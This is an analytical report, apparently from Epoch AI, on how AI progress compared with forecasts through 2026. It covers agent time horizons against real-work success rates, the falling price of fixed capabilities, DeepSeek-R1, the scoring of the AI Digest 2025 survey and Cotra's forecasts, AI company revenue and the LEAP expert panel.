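The writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published the same day as METR's update, that time horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside the companies that build it. He used OpenAI and Google records of how often their agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. Agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

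Naam compared these figures with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. Horizons estimated from the index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less and redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

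Part of the gap arises because, as Naam acknowledges, METR's contractors lack background knowledge, and an expert in the field might work up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied here, the remaining gap would be a factor of three or four. The index-based estimates also extrapolate into the range where METR considers its own measurements unreliable, so the true benchmark horizon could be shorter than the one Naam used.

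Whether the gap matters for forecasts depends on how fast the real-work horizon is growing. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by only about 20 months. But Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than the METR trend from June to October, so the gap is widening.

OpenAI's own summary of the data, in *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a more mixed picture. It shows the success rate on tasks of two to four hours rising from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the rate on tasks of four to eight hours rising from 13% to 35%. Fitting a logistic curve to each month's two figures, with each group placed in the middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. That is not far from METR's pace. On the same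 curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough, especially the 80% horizons, which are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the summary. But they suggest that Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth can both be right, because agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

The kind of work may explain the poor reliability. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code to run finished models. If agents often fail at some kinds of work even when the task is short, their average success rate stays below 80% until tasks are very short. The 80% horizon would then depend heavily on the mix of tasks researchers assign, and one difficult category could keep it low even as agents improve at everything else.

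Another test supports Naam's main point without using the companies' records. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

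## Did falling prices and DeepSeek-R1 outrun forecasts?

Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what an AI system can do, not what it costs to use. Between 2022 and 2026, the price of matching any given score fell many-fold. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the leading reasoning model of the previous autumn, at about one twenty-seventh of the price per token. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it.

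People often cite falling prices and DeepSeek-R1 as progress that came faster than forecast. The case is stronger for R1, because hardly anyone had made a numerical forecast of how fast prices would fall.

### The price of a fixed capability

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word, and usually quote a price per million tokens. Comparing the price of this year's best model with last year's doesn't show whether AI is getting cheaper, because the newer model can do more. Researchers therefore choose a benchmark score and find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. In a July 2026 note, METR defines the quantity being measured as the least expenditure needed to reach the score, which is undefined until some model can reach it.

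In 2025, Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks. One of its series starts with GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on the MMLU exams. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first ChatGPT.

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level or above | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | $0.75 |
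| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell by a factor of 286 in 1.84 years, or by a factor of about 21 a year. But about two-fifths of that decline, on a logarithmic scale, came from one price cut in March 2023, when OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was ten times cheaper. A series that starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo falls by a factor of only about 8 a year. Epoch fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the prices, rather than relying on the two end points, and its line for this series falls by a factor of about 16 a year.

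### Estimates from 1.7 to 900 times a year

Epoch repeated the calculation for several scores on each benchmark. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The median rose to 200 when Epoch excluded data from before 2024.

The highest estimates of how fast prices fell come from short series. Matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 and $0.12 in December. The price fell 62-fold in seven months, and a line through the four models in the series gives a drop of roughly 900-fold a year. Nobody has observed a 900-fold drop over a full year at that level, and Epoch doubted that the fastest trends would last.

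*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), from MIT's FutureTech group, gives much lower estimates. It multiplies each model's token price by the number of tokens the model used on a whole benchmark, and estimates that the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Its central estimates are 5.3 for GPQA Diamond, 11.7 for a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.7 for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The coding estimate is based on so few models that its 90% interval includes no fall at all.

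Epoch returned to the subject in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought*, in which Roodman (2026) measured the cost per question on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. He found that the cost had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year.

The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), by Louis Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute. Zhu estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%. Zhu built the kind of index that statisticians use for computers, relating the price of every model on sale to a capability score drawn from 64 benchmarks.

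| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 50 (range 9 to 900) |
| Epoch AI, 2025, newer data only | The same | 2024 to early 2025 | 200 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman | One benchmark question | 2023 to 2026 | 13 |
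| Zhu | Tokens, across all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how fast AI prices fall differ in large part because prices fall faster for newly reached capabilities than for older ones. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75-fold per year at first and 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern on GPQA Diamond, where the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold per year and the price of the lowest only 1.7-fold.

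Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch's: they count the extra tokens that newer models use, they start in 2024, leaving out the unusual early years, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The start date is a doubtful explanation because prices in Epoch's data fell faster after January 2024 than before. The end date may matter more, since Epoch's data stop in early 2025 and Gundlach and colleagues' data run later.

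The token count matters most for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, so Epoch left them out of its 2025 analysis. When Epoch compared the cost of whole evaluations with token prices, the largest difference was between a 200-fold and a 400-fold decline per year, a factor of two that extra tokens explain.

Token prices can also rise while the cost of a task falls. According to another analysis by Epoch AI, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only about threefold, which means GPT-5.2's tokens were nearly three times as expensive. A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year, at the lower end of the MIT range.

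Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Epoch and MIT track the cheapest capable models. That explains only part of his low figure, because even the cheapest capable models in his data fell in price by at most 2.3-fold a year. Usage also affects the result. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, his index fell about 7-fold a year when every model counted equally and about 21-fold when popular models counted for more, because buyers had moved to the models whose price for a given quality was dropping fastest.

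He also found no fall from January to July 2026, though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate one. Zhu could not establish any decline for completed tasks. But he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, taken in mid-2026, and applied it to every earlier month, so his result does not test Epoch's figure of 13 times a year.

All these estimates depend on benchmark scores, and some models may have seen the questions in training. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test showed signs of this. Leaving them out barely changed the ranking of models but cut his estimate of the yearly price fall from 40% to about 29%. List prices also may not reflect costs. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall may be subsidy. In 2025, Epoch had looked for evidence that shrinking profit margins explained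 the drop and found nothing clear.

Together, these sources show at most that abilities new to the market became ten or more times cheaper within a year, and that older abilities became two to five times cheaper.

### Why bills at the frontier still rose

Over the same years, the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. Their example shows how this can happen while prices fall. If the price of a given amount of computing falls tenfold, but one more point on the benchmark takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

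With reasoning models, developers can pay for a higher score by running the model for longer on each problem. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task when the strongest version of o3 set its record on ARC-AGI. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. The effect was much smaller on competition mathematics and coding, where the best scores rose 12% to 14% faster than scores at a constant cost.

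Some of the extra spending also buys more work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that time horizons grew about as fast when it counted only tasks that AI agents finished for a fixed share of what it would cost to pay a person. By that measure, agents cost more to run because the tasks got longer.

Higher spending on the best models also helps explain how AI companies' revenue grew quickly while the price of any given ability fell sharply.

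### Who had forecast the price of AI?

No one seems to have registered a price forecast for a fixed capability that included a date, a probability and a resolution rule. Steinhardt's contests covered only scores. Forecasting platforms have many questions about when AI will reach a benchmark score, and the ARC-AGI questions that set a cost limit come closest to a price forecast.

Industry statements are less precise. In November 2024 the venture capital firm a16z reported that the cost of a given level of AI performance was falling about tenfold a year. It expected the fall to continue but said the rate might slow, because some sources of savings, such as storing a model's parameters with fewer digits, might run out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.

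Altman's supporting example was weaker than his rule. He said that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. In Epoch's data, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and GPT-4o cost $7.50 at release, a fivefold drop. Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o mini gives a 144-fold drop, but GPT-4o mini is a smaller model that did not match GPT-4 on MMLU.

If a tenfold yearly fall in prices counts as a forecast, prices fell slightly faster than forecast by Epoch's 2026 estimate, about as fast by MIT's, and far more slowly by Zhu's. Because the result depends on the measure, the price record is poor evidence that progress in this period was either faster or slower than forecast.

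The XPT gives a better test of one component of falling prices, algorithmic progress, because its superforecasters had expected algorithms to improve by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.6 a year. To estimate how much algorithms contributed to falling prices, Gundlach and colleagues used only open-weight models, which sell close to cost because many companies can host them, and removed the 30% a year by which hardware was getting cheaper. That left a factor of about 3 a year, roughly twice the top of the superforecasters' range. The two figures measure slightly different things, since Gundlach and colleagues looked at the computing needed to run a model and the XPT figure was used to estimate the computing needed to train one. Still, the gap is in the same direction as the superforecasters' misses on MATH and MMLU.

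### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 and kept its training method secret. DeepSeek published R1 along with its training method on 20 January 2025.

DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3, a general language model it had released the month before. It gave the model problems whose answers a computer could check, mostly in mathematics and coding, and had it write several solutions to each. Training then made the model more likely to produce solutions like those that scored above the group's average. The rewards depended only on the final answer and the format, and no human showed the model how to reason. The resulting model, R1-Zero, learned to write longer solutions and review its own steps. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

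R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so for R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand well-written worked solutions and then applied the same trial-and-reward method. It used the improved model to generate several hundred thousand more examples, trained on those, and finished with another round of trial and reward that also covered general helpfulness. DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on R1's output, the smallest of which could run on a laptop.

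### R1 beside o1

DeepSeek's own comparison puts the two models close together.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.55 | $15 |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.19 | $60 |
| Parameters open to download | Yes, under the MIT licence | No |

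R1 led o1 by only 0.6 points on the 2024 AIME, which is less than one of its 30 problems, and by 0.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is one or two of its 500 tasks. On the science questions, o1 was clearly ahead. It is fair to say that R1's scores matched o1's, but not that they surpassed them.

The price and the licence were more unusual. The MIT licence allows anyone to copy, change and sell the model, so other companies could host it and compete with DeepSeek on price. Extrapolating from o1's price in September and R1's in January gives a fall of more than 10,000-fold per year. Two prices a few months apart don't establish a trend, and Epoch's fastest estimates have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

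R1's effect on the whole market was smaller. Zhu's index fell 14% in February 2025, the first month his data include R1, and he attributes about a third of that change to R1 and 13% of it to OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek lowered the price of reasoning by adding a cheap option, but competitors hardly changed the prices of their existing models that month.

### What the training cost covers

News reports often gave R1's training cost as $5.6 million, compared with the hundreds of millions that American companies were thought to spend. That figure is for DeepSeek-V3, the model that R1 started from. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.8 million hours of chip time used in V3's final training run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also omits salaries and the price of the chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek reported that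 the additional training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000.

The fair comparison for the $5.6 million is therefore the cost of a rival's final training run for a model of similar ability, not an American company's total spending. Companies seldom publish the cost of a final run.

### Nvidia's fall as a measure of surprise

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17%. The company lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss on record at the time. Investors seem to have reasoned that AI companies would buy fewer chips if good models needed so little computing.

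The fall in Nvidia's shares shows that many investors had not expected a model like R1, but it is a crude measure of how wrong they had been. DeepSeek had published V3 and its $5.6 million figure a month earlier without any comparable reaction, so the market was responding partly to publicity. The shares regained about 9% the next day but were still roughly a tenth below their earlier price. The drop also reflected both how quickly a cheap model had appeared and what investors thought cheap models would do to demand for chips. An investor could have forecast R1 perfectly and still have been wrong about Nvidia, because lower prices can lead people to use much more AI.

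### Had anyone expected an open rival to o1?

According to Gundlach and colleagues, Epoch found in 2024 that open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed models. That lag implied an open-weight match for o1 in about September 2025. R1 arrived a little over four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, and less than seven weeks after the full version. It was therefore about eight months early, though one model beating an average is weak evidence that the estimate was biased.

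At least one published prediction anticipated a model like R1. In October 2024, the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted that an open-source alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning benchmarks within a year. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* grades the prediction a hit, citing R1's scores on AIME, MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified. Its *The Calls We Got Right* describes the prediction as the publishers' best by degree of difficulty and says R1 fulfilled it within three months.

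The prediction carried no probability, so it cannot receive a Brier score. It was one of ten that year, which its publishers graded as five hits, two partly right and three misses. They have graded 69 of their own predictions since 2018 and counted 33 as hits. A stricter judge might say that leads of less than one point do not amount to surpassing o1. Even so, the prediction shows that a month after o1's release, people who followed the field could already foresee an open rival.

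Neither this prediction nor Epoch's estimate of the lag was a numerical forecast of when an open model would catch up with o1, so R1, unlike the Olympiad results, cannot be used to measure forecasters' errors. It does support the claim that open-weight models caught up faster than their past record suggested.

### The open-weight lag since R1

The lag depends heavily on how one measures it. In October 2025, Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to estimate that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Its 2024 study had compared models on individual benchmarks and on the computing used to train them, so part of the drop from a year to three months may come from the change of method. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023.

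The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months in its December 2025 trends report, and said the gap had narrowed over two years. If we accept the 2024 estimate as stated, all of these figures mean that open-weight models caught up faster than it implied. None of the figures covers models released later in 2026.

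In October 2025 the State of AI Report predicted that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders on a major leaderboard. It counted the prediction as correct after Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 took first place in a web-development ranking in July 2026, although the publishers noted that the model led on one kind of task, not overall. That same month, NVIDIA's open-weight system reached the gold cutoff at the Mathematical Olympiad, a year after OpenAI and Google DeepMind but close to when Metaculus forecasters had expected it.

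Cost also affects how far open models lag behind closed ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the price and accuracy of models on GPQA Diamond in November 2025. Open-weight models offered the best value at low and middling prices, while closed models took most of the top places for accuracy. Hardware limits add to the lag for individuals. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A company that needs a cheap model for routine work might therefore face no lag, while someone who wants the strongest system for hard science questions would still have to pay a closed provider.

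## How well did AI-focused forecasters predict 2025?

Hardly anyone registered a forecast of AI prices, but around the end of 2024 several hundred people forecast what AI companies' revenue would be a year later. They also forecast benchmark scores, the risk ratings OpenAI would give its own models, and public concern about AI. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the survey with the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario. The median forecast was close to the result on most benchmarks, but revenue was almost twice as high as forecast.

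### Who took part

Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and that 421 people remained after they filtered the data. Every question was optional. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so the leaderboard results can be used to compare forecasters who answered before and after the announcement. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked forecasters answered before it and 275 after.

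The organisers recruited mainly through X and their newsletter. Epoch AI found that 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers, by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would cause extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The group also expected advanced AI much sooner than the XPT participants had, though the definitions differed. General scepticism about AI therefore can't be the reason if the AI Digest group forecast too little progress.

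### Forecasts and outcomes

Respondents could add an 80% range to each numerical forecast, and 111 to 149 people gave a valid one, depending on the question. The last column shows the share of those ranges that contained the outcome.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome at end of 2025 | 80% ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
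| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

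Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, where many respondents expected scores to reach the ceiling quickly. An unbiased group would see four or more of five results above its median about 19% of the time, and two of the four were only slightly above it, so the benchmark scores give little sign of bias in either direction.

The ranges were also about the right width, with 77% containing the outcome on average. But everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so this average reflects how surprising 2025 was more than how well calibrated respondents are in general. Revenue was the biggest surprise, and more than four in ten ranges missed it.

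Some of the close matches overstate the forecasters' accuracy. On FrontierMath, the median forecast made before o3 was below 24%, a score that o3 reached within weeks. Forecasts made after o3 were somewhat too high, and the two groups' errors partly cancelled out, so the combined median was close to the result. RE-Bench is a set of seven research problems on which a strong human reference solution scores 1. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the problems, and Epoch AI thinks that other companies' models might have scored higher.

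OSWorld is even harder to interpret, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025. The median respondent expected AI to close most of the gap to computer-science students, who had completed 72.4% of the original tasks. AI closed the whole gap, at least on the revised tasks. Some respondents who gave low forecasts thought the tasks required understanding images of the screen, but AI can do many of them without the graphical interface.

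Forecasters who expected advanced AI soon were no more accurate than the others. Those whose median date for its arrival was 2030 or earlier predicted benchmark results slightly less accurately than those with later dates, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Cybench

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from four hacking competitions in which professional teams look for vulnerabilities in computer programs. The fastest team needed two minutes for the easiest task and almost 25 hours for the hardest. The median forecast was 62%, 20 points too low.

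Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents. Some cited the difficulty of the tasks and did not extrapolate from past scores. Others based their forecasts partly on the expectation that AI companies would not publish high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests might also help with real attacks and so attract scrutiny. But Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had reimplemented, or 82%.

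The organisers had also given respondents an outdated best score of 35%, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have given 72% from a starting point of 45%. The outdated score could therefore explain about half the miss, if respondents based their forecasts on it. The rest came from faster progress than they expected. On OpenAI's own set of professional hacking problems, the best score had risen from 23% for o1 to 70% for its Deep Research agent by May 2025.

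### OpenAI's risk ratings

OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. The organisers asked, for each area, whether OpenAI would report a higher rating by the end of 2025.

| Area | Increase in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
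| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as assigning 50% to every question. Most of the error comes from the question on weapons.

A model could earn a high rating for weapons risk either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving people with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a known kind of weapon. Many respondents argued that models would not come up with truly novel threats. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but helping novices was enough for a high rating, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met that standard. Respondents may also have expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk, but that expectation would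 have lowered their forecasts in the other areas too.

This miss is weaker evidence than the one on Cybench, because 30% is not a remote chance. The resolution also required judgment, because OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question unresolved, and OpenAI's newest models at the time did not reach the high rating under the new rules. The later "yes" depends on treating the old and new thresholds as equivalent.

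### Revenue

The revenue question covered only companies that sell little besides AI, to keep income from search or cloud services out of the result. Forecasters had to predict the run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The organisers listed $3.6 billion for OpenAI, about $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, a total of $4.7 billion. They also mentioned OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion for the whole of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, only $4.4 billion above that projection, to cover the other two companies and any growth in OpenAI's sales during the year.

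Some respondents may have thought the question was about total revenue for 2025, which would be lower than the December run rate. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant the run rate and two the full year, while the other 22 were unclear. Any confusion would have mattered little, since anyone who multiplied the figures on the page by a growth rate would have got the same answer under either reading.

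The outdated baseline was a bigger problem. OpenAI's $3.6 billion dated from August 2024, and by December its run rate was around $5.5 billion. With $0.9 billion for Anthropic, the correct total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two to three times in a year, and the median forecast implied slightly more growth than that.

| Baseline | Growth | Run rate at end of 2025 |
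|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion, as listed | 3.4 times, implied by the median forecast | $16 billion |
| $6.4 billion, corrected | 3 times | $19.2 billion |
| $6.4 billion, corrected | 3.4 times | $21.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion, corrected | 4.8 times, the actual growth | $30.4 billion |

The correction therefore removes between a fifth and two-fifths of the error. OpenAI's growth from August to December 2024 was equivalent to about 3.6 times a year, so a forecaster who knew the correct baseline and extended that pace to all three companies would have reached only about $23 billion. The median forecast did not allow for growth speeding up during 2025, as it did, although more than half of the 80% ranges reached $30.4 billion. Three forecasters on Metaculus, which ran the same question, put the total at $19.7 billion while the question was still open.

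The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI models become more impressive as fast as optimists expect, but more useful only as fast as sceptics expect. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports him, with revenue as a possible counterexample. The respondents were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone, yet AI companies earned nearly twice as much revenue as the respondents forecast. This is only one revenue total, dominated by two companies, so it can't settle whether Patel is right.

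Respondents overestimated public concern. A few expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, because they thought job losses and safety fears would alarm people. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a round number, such as 1% or 2%.

### Cotra's scorecard

Ajeya Cotra finished third in the survey. She submitted her forecasts on 13 December 2024, a week before OpenAI announced o3, and reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3 made a large jump. Her forecasts of the risk ratings were reasonably accurate, but she somewhat overestimated public concern.

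She said she "completely bombed" the revenue forecast, predicting about $17 billion when the result was about $30.5 billion. She had misread the question as asking for the full year's revenue, which did come out close to $17 billion. But the misreading did not cause the error, because she had calculated her forecast by multiplying the organisers' baseline by 3.8. Multiplying the correct baseline by 3.8 gives about $24 billion, which is still a fifth too low.

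Cotra called her results the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI is in the real world. She thought she had made the conventional mistake in earlier years, but had no registered forecasts to check. The other respondents were also far too low on revenue, but their median was not generally too high on benchmarks. Still, revenue exceeded the forecast of $16 billion, so the conventional pattern does not always hold.

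### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. The launch announcement contains no medians because it was published before the answers came in, but Manifold traders have bet on some of the same questions. Prices in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* imply a median of just under four months, close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reported for METR's November update.

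Cotra published her forecasts for 2026 in the same January review. Besides numerical forecasts, she listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year and five that she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them as of 13 August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

AI had clearly done two of the likely tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple visual novel. Among the unlikely tasks, it was debatable whether AI could write a publishable mathematics paper, since it had found the proofs but might not be able to explain them well. It clearly still could not plan a 100-guest wedding.

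Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The tally suggests a smaller gap, since her probabilities implied that AI would complete five of the ten tasks by the end of December, and it had completed three or four with a little over 60% of the year gone. She also noted that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

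She forecast a combined revenue run rate of $110 billion for December 2026, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase, but $110 billion is only 3.6 times the 2025 figure. The available figures for late 2026 vary in quality.

| Company | Figure | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Run rate of $81 billion | 31 October | Company filing |
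| Anthropic | Quarterly revenue of $17 billion | July to September | Company report |
| OpenAI | Run rate of about $50 billion | September and end of November | Press reports |
| OpenAI | Run rate of nearly $70 billion | September | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI | Quarterly revenue of $10 billion | July to September | Unnamed person |

Anthropic reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion as of October 31 in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives the most recent figure for OpenAI. Together they come to $131 billion without xAI, which is 19% above Cotra's median forecast for December and well inside her range. In 2025, the outcome was 1.8 times her forecast.

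The $70 billion run rate is from Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, and it fits poorly with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the quarterly figure to a person familiar with the matter. A $70 billion run rate means revenue of $5.8 billion in September, which leaves about $2.1 billion each for July and August. That is slightly less than the monthly average in the previous quarter, so sales would have had to stall for two months and then almost triple. The $50 billion figure requires no such jump. Mills's sources may have been counting signed contracts that had not yet produced revenue.

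The two companies also count revenue differently. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some of these sales. A common standard would lower the combined total, but Anthropic's figure would have to shrink by about a quarter for that total to fall to $110 billion.

Growth was slowing by the autumn. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a warning in the company's filing that growth may slow sharply. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026), investors had cut their year-end forecasts for Anthropic to about $74 billion, which its run rate passed by the end of October. But OpenAI's run rate did not grow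 in October or November, and its performance for the quarter was nearly 20% below its internal projections.

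## Which biology, hacking and coding results beat expert forecasts?

The AI Digest survey drew its respondents mainly from X and a newsletter, so it is weak evidence of what established experts expected. LEAP recruits such experts, and its forecasts of time horizons and FrontierMath scores were also too low. In coding and biology, AI reached scores within months that most experts had expected to take about five years or more. In hacking, AI improved faster than the British government's trend estimates, though hardly anyone had recorded a forecast that could be scored. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners do real laboratory work.

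### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* counts 339 experts who answered at least one of the first three surveys. They are computer scientists who study AI, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors and those on *Time*'s lists of influential people in AI. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

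Each question comes with background, past figures where they exist and a resolution rule. On most numerical questions, members give a median forecast and a range around it. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster 90. The institute pays more for accurate forecasts, using scoring rules that reward people for reporting what they believe.

Experts who agree to take part may differ from those who decline. Of those who responded, 28% had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of those invited, and 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of those invited. The results barely changed when the institute reweighted the answers to correct for this. The four kinds of expert also made similar forecasts, so the low forecasts didn't come only from people outside computer science.

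### The dispute over the 23% figure

The institute misreported one of LEAP's early results. Its November 2025 paper described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI by the end of 2030 and stated that the average expert gave the rapid one a 23% chance. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The 23% was therefore a forecast of a vote share, which can differ widely from the chance of rapid progress.

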